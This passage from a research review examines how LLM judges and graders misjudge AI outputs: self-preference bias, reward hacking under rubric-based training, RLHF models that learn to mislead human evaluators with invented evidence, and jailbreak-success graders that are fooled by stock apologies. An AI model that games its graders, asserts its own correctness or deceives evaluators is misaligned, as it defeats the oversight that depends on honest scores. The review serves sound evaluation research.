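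The analysis covered only criteria that an answer had failed, and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. Dividing the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on unrelated models' answers gives a ratio, where 1 means no self-preference. A judge that was equally lenient towards every model would still score 1.

On the formatting instructions, most ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and few were clearly different from 1. On code, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, GPT-oss-120B had 6, and GPT-5 had 20. At that last ratio, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures would wrongly pass 20% of its own. Yet 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct, the highest accuracy of any judge in the experiment, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

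Some of this apparent favouritism may be the same misunderstanding repeated. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem, it will write code that fails and may misread the problem again when it judges the code. This inflates the score just as much as favouritism does. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted when they controlled for task difficulty and judge quality, and they found a similar pattern when judges graded other models from their own families.

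Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. No program can check these criteria, so they took the majority vote of a panel of five judges from different families as the standard. GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than the panel did, and across all the models self-preference shifted scores by up to ten points. These figures probably understate the bias, since every family tested also had a member on the panel.

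Judges favoured themselves more on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy, and more on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit. This is a concern for safety testing because many dimensions in safety audits, such as the "user deception" score in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1, describe faults.

On the formatting instructions, judges still showed much less self-preference when they used a checklist of criteria or gave a single overall score than when they chose between two complete answers. Taking a majority vote of five judges reduced the bias further but did not remove it.

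### Whether stronger judges are fairer

One remedy is to use a more capable judge, which helped in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Their smallest Qwen2.5 judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, overstated its own win rate by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found no such pattern among 20 models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every model's answers to 100 general requests, then treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of ten. Each model judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders. They measured bias as how often a model chose its own answer both times, minus how often it chose a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

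Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Thirteen of the models could reliably spot a much better answer, but only three of them had a bias of less than eight points in either direction. Models that wrote better answers were no fairer as judges than the rest.

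The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Roytburg and colleagues used their substitution check to reanalyse the answers that Chen and colleagues had published. The table shows the share of each Qwen2.5 judge's vote that went to an inferior answer, first when the judge had written it and then when another model had.

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Vote for its own inferior answer | Vote for another model's inferior answer | Difference (points) |
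|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was effectively guessing. It voted for bad answers half the time, whether they were its own or another model's. Larger judges made fewer mistakes overall, which is why Chen and colleagues saw the bias shrink. But their remaining mistakes depended increasingly on which model had written the answer. The 32-billion-parameter judge was more than twice as likely to be wrong in its own favour as in another model's.

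A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may depend on which model wrote the answer, and those are the mistakes that can lead a developer to measure a safety gain that isn't real.

Yang and colleagues' figures for individual models deserve less weight than the overall pattern. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal, so some pairs treated as equal probably were not equal. The baseline also averages over answers in many styles, so if a judge writes long answers and prefers long answers from any source, the method counts this as self-preference. Some of the rival answers came from other models in the judge's family, so the method cannot separate self-preference from family preference, as the researchers acknowledge.

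A family's bias can change between versions and tasks, so finding no bias in one judge on one task is weak evidence about the next version or a different task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked its own down in Yang and colleagues' comparisons. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was neutral on formatting instructions and favoured itself on programming problems. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was nearly neutral in Yang and colleagues' test, with a bias of 2.4 points, but the later DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured itself by 22.6 points.

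### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Anthropic has tested its own graders in a different way. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to selected partners in April 2026, says it did so because a grader might judge a transcript more leniently if it recognised the tested model as Claude.

The test used artificial transcripts of an AI agent, all written by a small Claude model that was not one of the graders. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt named either Claude or another company's model as the source of the transcript, and the grader scored how safely the agent had behaved. The measure of bias was how much the score rose when the prompt named Claude.

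Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient towards transcripts with Claude's name on them, especially when the system prompt identified it as Claude. Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured them in three of the four versions of the test. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of ten. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero.

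This is useful evidence about one risk, that a grader will favour transcripts it recognises as Claude's. If telling a grader that Claude wrote a transcript hardly changes its score, the score should not change much when the grader works out the author itself. Panickssery and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by swapping the labels on summaries. On one of their two news datasets, both models preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name. The newest Claude graders seem much less affected by labels.

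The test measures how a grader reacts to a name, so it cannot detect a preference for familiar text. Every transcript came from the same small Claude model, so the text was equally familiar whichever name the prompt gave. Suppose a grader gives any transcript written by a Claude model an extra half point because it finds the style easy to follow. It would add the half point under both names, which would not affect the difference between the two scores. The same limitation applies to the 0.1-point bias reported later for Mythos 5.1. Detecting the half point would require transcripts from several families, with no names attached and a trusted verdict on each.

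### How the results fit together

Roytburg and colleagues' finding that uncertainty explains about 90% of measured self-preference is compatible with the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found in all four of their families, because the two studies used different starting points. Roytburg and colleagues began with every vote that a judge gave its own inferior answers, and most of those votes were ordinary mistakes. Awuni and colleagues subtracted other judges' verdicts from the start. The preference left after accounting for these effects is similar in size. On general requests, the Qwen2.5 judges with at least seven billion parameters had a remainder of 5 to 12 points, and Awuni and colleagues' average lift was 6.7.

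A judge comparing two answers could therefore plausibly favour its own family's by several points, though the bias varies with the judge and the task and is sometimes against its own family. The bias matters most when rival models are close. Awuni and colleagues estimate that, relative to a balanced panel, adding a judge related to one of the candidates changes the winner or creates or breaks a tie in 18.5% of comparisons.

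Family bias may not distort a comparison between a new model and its predecessor, because the bias would cancel out if the judge favoured both equally. Spiliopoulou and colleagues come closest to testing whether it does. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured two successive generations of older Claude models, but did not report whether it favoured one more than the other.

The evidence on safety is thinner still. Spiliopoulou and colleagues left potentially harmful requests out of their main data. A smaller supplementary analysis included crowdworkers' ratings of harmlessness, and GPT-4 and an early Claude model both favoured their own answers. But it pooled harmlessness with four other qualities, so it cannot show whether the bias affected safety verdicts. Awuni and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used general requests, and Pombal and colleagues used formatting, programming and medical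 conversations. The truthfulness results come from small models that are now well behind the best models, and other language models decided which answer was more truthful.

Of these experiments, only Anthropic's had models grade plainly unsafe behaviour, and it varied only the name in the prompt. None measured whether a judge passes harmful replies from its own family more often than equally harmful replies from another family when nothing in the prompt reveals the author.

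## Experiments in which a model is trained or revised against its own grader

The judges in those experiments graded text that nobody had optimised to score well with them. During development, a grader's scores often decide which answers a model learns to give, so the model is optimised for the same scores that are used to measure it. Researchers can test whether a gain is real by letting a model raise its score with one grader, then checking whether scores from people or an independent grader also rise on the same outputs.

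### Revising against its own feedback

The simplest experiment involves no training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested changes, which the author used to rewrite it. This cycle ran five times. Three people from a team of 23 then graded each version with the same rubric.

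When GPT-3.5 both wrote and graded the essays, its scores started close to the human scores, climbed well above them, and stayed high while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only part of the rubric on which the human scores also rose steadily. GPT-4 overrated its own essays too, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Self-grading alone does not explain the gap between the model's scores and the human ones. A separate copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave scores similar to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the exchange. Pan and colleagues suspect that seeing the same exchange leads the author and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

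In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran ten rounds of self-revision on translations into English, among other tasks. The model kept a revision only if it gave the revision a higher score, so its grading errors also affected which drafts survived. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about formerly diabetic mice as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation read "non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now scored it 0.

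On a sample of Yoruba translations, GPT-4 initially scored its own work 8.1 points higher than the human rater did, and after ten rounds of revision the gap was 14.6 points. The gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The rater found no measurable improvement in any model's translations, so the gains in the models' own scores were grading error. There was only one rater, a graduate student, but an automatic comparison with reference translations gave the same result.

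### Learning from the grader's text

Training a model on text that a grader wrote can also make the model suit that grader. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the small ones against each other.

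Their leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average win rate that the two judges in a pair give that student. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 40% of those judged by Gemini, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage and the equivalent one for Gemini's student.

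The table gives the results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The examples use the GPT side of each pair.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training text | Example | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o judges its own student | 23.6% |
| One generation removed | GPT-4o judges a student of its student | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | GPT-4 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student | 8.9% |
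| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student | 2.8% |

If the two judges are equally biased, a score of 23.6% means that each judge picks its own student as the winner about 62% of the time, while the other judge picks that student about 38% of the time. That difference is large, but the score was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The measure also has no human standard, so it shows that the judges' disagreement depends on which model each student learned from, but not which judge is more accurate.

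The score depended heavily on how the student learned from the teacher. It was 23.6% when students imitated the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when they learned only from the teacher's choices between pairs of existing answers. Mixing in text from other sources lowered the score in proportion, with no threshold below which the bias vanished.

The judges could not recognise their own students' answers much better than chance, so hiding the author's identity would not help. A small classifier could still tell three students apart with 82% accuracy, showing that the teachers had left some mark on the text. Part of that mark was style, since the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits.

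These results make it more plausible that a judge's favouritism grows when a new version learns from the judge's text, a possibility the self-preference experiments did not test. But Li and colleagues compared students of different teachers, not successive versions of a model, so the size of the effect between real releases is unknown.

### Training on a grader's scores

The strongest pressure comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each against a checklist, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This repeats for hundreds of steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the risk with a simple equation:

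judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

"Reward hacking" occurs when training raises the bias term instead of the quality.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions using scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. A developer who watched only the training grader would have released the last version and reported it as the best, although Claude had scored an earlier version higher. In a second run, on science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

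A judge that was merely stricter would have scored every version lower, but its scores would not have fallen while the other judge's rose. Claude's errors could also have changed as the answers changed, so the researchers checked the answers and found that they had become more alike and more formulaic. Scoring each step on a random subset of the checklist helped a little, reducing the fall on science questions to between 16 and 18 points.

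Training against a better grader produces fewer gains that other graders reject. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as grader, then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the answers. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run. With GPT-OSS-120B as grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

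Even the stronger grader's gain depended on the checklist. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model to the original on 86% of prompts when using the medical checklists, but preferred the original on 78% when comparing overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. An outside judge using the developer's rubric would therefore have confirmed a gain that it would have rejected without the rubric.

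None of these runs used a grader from the trained model's own family, so the problem can occur without a shared family. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, come closest to directly comparing training with same-family and different-family graders. They trained Qwen3 judges on verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then used those judges to train two Qwen models and a Llama model on general requests. With judges that scored responses without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually reached the maximum score of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for all of them collapsed. The outcome was much the same for the Qwen models and the Llama model.

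Checking the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training would not have predicted this. On ordinary answers, the largest of these judges agreed with it at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88. A smaller judge that reasoned before scoring reached only 0.89, yet gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to the models trained with that judge. Agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence of agreement on the unusual answers that models will find during training.

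The high scores from gpt-oss-120b were also misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the Llama model's outputs, they found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of answering better. GPT-4.1, which took no part in the training, still preferred the Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. An outside judge therefore doesn't always detect the deception. However, GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, whose verdicts and reasoning had shaped the training judge.

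A grader's scores can also stop separating better answers from worse ones when too many reach the top of the scale. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), after 600 steps the grader gave full marks to all eight answers for 41% of prompts. Some responses had earned high scores by asserting their own correctness, and the average score fell when Qwen3-32B regraded the suspect responses.

### Gains that held up

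The best evidence for self-grading comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score they gave rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

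Several precautions probably helped. The grader could see a checklist and a reference solution, both drawn from a published paper, that were hidden from the model writing the plan. It had to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it, and the researchers capped the plan's length so that the model couldn't raise its score by writing more. They also monitored the training with Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside grader. Around step 120, Claude's scores began to diverge from the self-graded ones, which kept rising, so the researchers used the version from step 100. The result therefore supports self-grading when an outside grader's scores are used to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show that the self-graded score was reliable by itself.

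The grader's blind spots still affected the plans. Its scores for efficiency in cost and effort rose during training, while Claude's fell. The experts' judgments were closer to Claude's. The experts found the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons, because it tended to include needless steps.

Other gains have held up when the judge was changed. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that training with any of three graders produced models of similar quality, all clearly better than the starting model according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), a small Qwen model's average on instruction-following tests rose from 52.1 to 55.1 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced GPT-5-mini as the evaluator, and the paper's method still ranked first among those compared. Neither result involves human graders.

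*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds a small human check. Four model judges preferred the trained model to the original in 57% to 62% of comparisons. By majority verdict, human raters preferred the trained model in 51% of comparisons and the original in 9%, and the rest were ties. The raters were not experts, but they agreed with the model judges that training had improved the model.

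### Using people as the final check

A developer can train a model on feedback from a model without also using a model to grade the result. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early safety experiment at Anthropic that did this. One of the company's models first criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies according to a short list of principles, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten replies. A language model then chose the less harmful of two replies for about 183,000 prompts, and the researchers used those choices as the harmlessness signal for reinforcement learning. No person labelled replies as harmful or harmless for this training.

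The claim that the resulting model was less harmful rested on the judgments of crowdworkers, who made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. They preferred the models trained on AI feedback to those trained on human judgments of harm. The instructions somewhat favoured that result, because crowdworkers had to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas the human judgments used to train the older models had probably rewarded evasiveness. Bai and colleagues also found that too much training made the model preachy, with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in many replies.

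Human comparisons can also show that there is little gain. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) had crowdworkers compare a model trained on principles from the public with one trained on a standard set, with 500 comparisons per pair of models. The standard model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant.

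People can be fooled as well, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgment. The reward for answers came from models trained on human ratings, and the reward for programs came from passing two simple tests of the kind that people tend to write. Evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and the team compared their verdicts with an answer key or a full set of software tests.

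Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

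In the first row, the share of failures that the human evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%. A comparison of the original and trained models graded by humans would therefore have the same flaw as one graded by a model whose errors change between the two. Carelessness does not explain the drop, because the evaluators spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the originals, and slightly longer on programs. But the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and their faulty programs passed the evaluators' own tests.

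The human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were a weak check partly because the training reward was modeled on the kind of judgment they would make. When the reward was based on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues were better placed to judge, because the training reward did not come from their judgments and they had 45 minutes for each comparison. But many developers train their models on human preferences, so a panel of hurried raters may share the weaknesses that the training has already exploited.

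## Human checks of graders that score resistance to harmful requests

Developers who say that a new model is harder to misuse usually cite a lower attack success rate, and a language model usually decides which attacks succeeded. Several research teams have checked such graders by having people label the same replies. These labellers have an easier job than the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, who had a few minutes to find a well-hidden error. The labellers mainly have to see whether a reply gives the harmful help the user asked for, although few could tell whether the instructions would work.

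### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests that an attacker eventually gets answered, so it depends on how many tries the attacker has. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a study that compared an attack scored on one try per request with another scored on 392. If each try has a 1% chance of working, 392 tries will succeed at least once on 98% of requests. They also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each without any attack, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

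Extra tries also give a grader more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a model never complies, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of its refusals. With one try per request, the measured success rate is 1%. With 50 tries and independent errors, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If a new version words its refusals more plainly and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.5%, the measured success rate falls to 22%. The developer would see a large gain in robustness even though neither version ever gave harmful help.

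The score also depends on which requests are tested. Models in the earlier comparison complied with 31% to 52% of those 160 requests without any attack, partly because many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities had an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A new model version that refuses more of the harmless requests would score better without being any safer.

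### Eight graders on the same replies

Researchers often rely on their grading tool to define a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Sixty-six of the papers reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on the grader's. Thirty-nine papers used a safety classifier, 35 used a language model with a judging prompt, and 13 used people, often in combination.

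Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of grader matters. They ran an automated attack on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same 520 harmful requests, which produced 1,040 replies. One of the researchers labelled every reply without seeing any grader's results and judged 48 of the attacks successful. The team compared these labels with those of eight graders: a list of refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different prompts from the papers they had reviewed.

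| Grader | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
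| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |

The eight graders measured success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their agreement with the human labels beyond chance (kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. All eight gave the same label to 928 of the replies. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes, so the graders disagreed most about the replies that determine the score.

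Some of the disagreement came from the cutoff used to convert scores into a yes or no. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, as some of the reviewed papers do, lowered the rate to 1.3% and kappa from 0.65 to 0.31. On the 0–10 scale, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cutoff moved, because GPT-4o scored most replies near one end or the other. A developer could therefore produce an apparent safety gain by changing the cutoff between releases, and readers who saw only the success rate could not detect the change.

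Graders also differed in what they counted as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o with one of its prompts treated it as parody. Other disagreements were mistakes. OpenAI Moderation, which was given each reply without the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels also depend on the labeller's criteria for harm, and another labeller might have chosen differently. This one counted any reply that offered steps for weapons or hacking, even if the steps might not work, but counted fake news only if it could cause harm.

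Llama 3 is the successor to Llama 2, so the same data allow a before-and-after comparison. The success rate measured by the HarmBench classifier fell by more than half, from 4.4% to 1.9%, while the human labels show a slight rise, well within chance. The classifier identified 17 of the 22 successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, and 14 of the 16 it missed were replies to requests for misinformation. The rate measured by OpenAI Moderation rose from 3.5% to 7.7%. It flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the labeller did not, and 32 of those were refusals by the phrase-list test. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the rise measured by OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant, but the fall measured by the classifier was not. A developer relying on either grader could have reported a change in safety that the human labels do not support.

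### Judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found much worse performance from four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. The audit put 100 harmful requests to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using five methods that ranged from asking plainly to automated attacks. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then built a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and method. The judges were right little more than half the time on this set.

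Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the reply, how the request was made and what it was about. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the score cutoff for calling a reply harmful would not have helped much. JailJudge, for example, scored a randomly chosen harmful reply from the Llama model higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

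But these figures cover only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which makes the test unusually hard. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 harmless ones, so it is right 99% of the time. If researchers retest the judge on only the 180 flagged replies, it flags them all again and is right 50% of the time. A second judge that makes similar errors would do about as badly. A judge can therefore score near chance on preselected replies and still be highly accurate on everything a model writes.

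The audit is strong evidence about false alarms. The labellers rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of the first judge's flags were right. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but the counts fit its report that fewer replies received each successive rating from 1 to 5.) False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts, such as one in the audit that tried up to 10,000 times per request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate by the judge's count, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were right.

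That correction can only lower a success rate, because it removes false alarms without adding the successes that the judge missed. The audit's labels cannot show how many successes the judge missed.

The judges also tended to misjudge the same replies. On some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. At least three of the four judges were each right no more than 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had misjudged. Adding more judges of the same kind would not correct their shared errors.

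### Which way the errors run

Audits that include replies the grader did not flag can also measure misses. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the audit most relevant to current models, in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. They labelled 600 replies from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and counted an attack as successful only if all three scores reached their cutoffs. It missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones, so it understated how often the attacks worked. The miss rate was nearly the same for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok (23.0%), the only two models with confirmed successes in the sample, so misses should not distort the comparison between them much.

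*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also found that its grader undercounted successful attacks. One person labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the grader had caught 69% of the replies this person labelled as successful attacks. The grader would probably do better on ordinary replies, because the sample consisted mostly of replies on which it had given conflicting verdicts or none. In one experiment, replacing the grader's verdicts with human labels where available raised the attack success rate by up to six percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

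*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports errors in the opposite direction. In one audit, false alarms made up 25.9% of all replies and misses 0.7%, so the grader greatly overstated how vulnerable the models were. Whether a grader is too strict or too lenient depends on the grader, its instructions and the replies, so a developer cannot apply a standard correction.

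People find some of these replies hard to judge too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 replies, many chosen because automatic judges had disagreed about them. After settling their own disagreements, the researchers still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial compliance. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and a version of Llama Guard 102 times (77%).

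Some apparent grader errors are mistakes by the human labeller. Timm and colleagues had people rejudge the 84 replies on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The new label matched the grader's verdict on 18 of them, which lowered the measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Because nobody rechecked the replies on which the grader and the labeller had agreed, this step could only raise the grader's measured accuracy.

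### Apologies and other matters of style

Models usually apologise when they refuse, so an apology is a good sign that a reply is safe. It stops being one when a model starts apologising and then helping anyway. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how much judges rely on apologies, using 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts and 11 judges from five model families. In one test, each judge compared an answer with the same answer with an apology added at the front. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic version safer. This is the source of the 98% shift mentioned earlier.

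The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where two models had written different answers. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. If a developer compared two equally safe versions of a model in this way, the new one could win 65% of the comparisons just by apologising more. Some judges were barely affected, and with Command R as the judge, the apologetic model's win rate fell by eight points.

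How often a judge agreed with people did not predict how much an apology in the answer would affect its verdicts. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, but it agreed with human verdicts only 62% of the time, tied for the lowest rate among the 11 judges. GPT-4 Turbo, the most affected, agreed 67% of the time. A judge can agree with people on ordinary answers because apologies and safety usually go together, then fail on a new model whose answers don't follow that pattern.

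Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, which decide by majority vote. The best one combined three judges chosen partly for their opposing biases. It was much less sensitive to style than most single judges, and its 70% agreement with people was close to the best single judge's 71%. But apologies and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts. A jury chosen without checking for such biases could easily consist of judges that all favour apologies.

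Safety tests more often score one reply at a time. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested graders this way, adding a stock refusal to the start of 300 harmful replies without changing the rest. GPT-4o-mini then changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". The figure was 8.3% for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Taking the majority of three GPT-4o-mini verdicts barely helped, since 18.2% still changed.

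On these figures, a habit of apologising could look like a gain in robustness. Suppose two versions of a model each give harmful help in 200 of 1,000 tests, but the new version always starts with a stock refusal. GPT-4o-mini caught 97% of harmful replies in their original form, so it would flag about 194 of the old version's. The stock refusals would make it miss a fifth of those, so it would flag only about 155 of the new version's. Ignoring false alarms, the measured attack success rate would fall from 19.4% to 15.5%, although the true rate is 20% for both versions.

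A shorter prompt, which told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, removed most of this effect, cutting the share of changed verdicts to 1.7%. The original prompt had also told it to judge content and not tone, and had warned that a reply can begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. With the shorter prompt, the measured rate in the example would fall only from 19.4% to 19.1%.

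Zhou and colleagues added text to harmful replies or refusals, and two people checked 100 replies whose verdicts changed afterwards. They confirmed 90 of the changes as grading errors. The original dataset had mislabelled the other ten replies as refusals. Only one of the two people was independent of the study, and that person saw 40 of the 145 replies in the full check.

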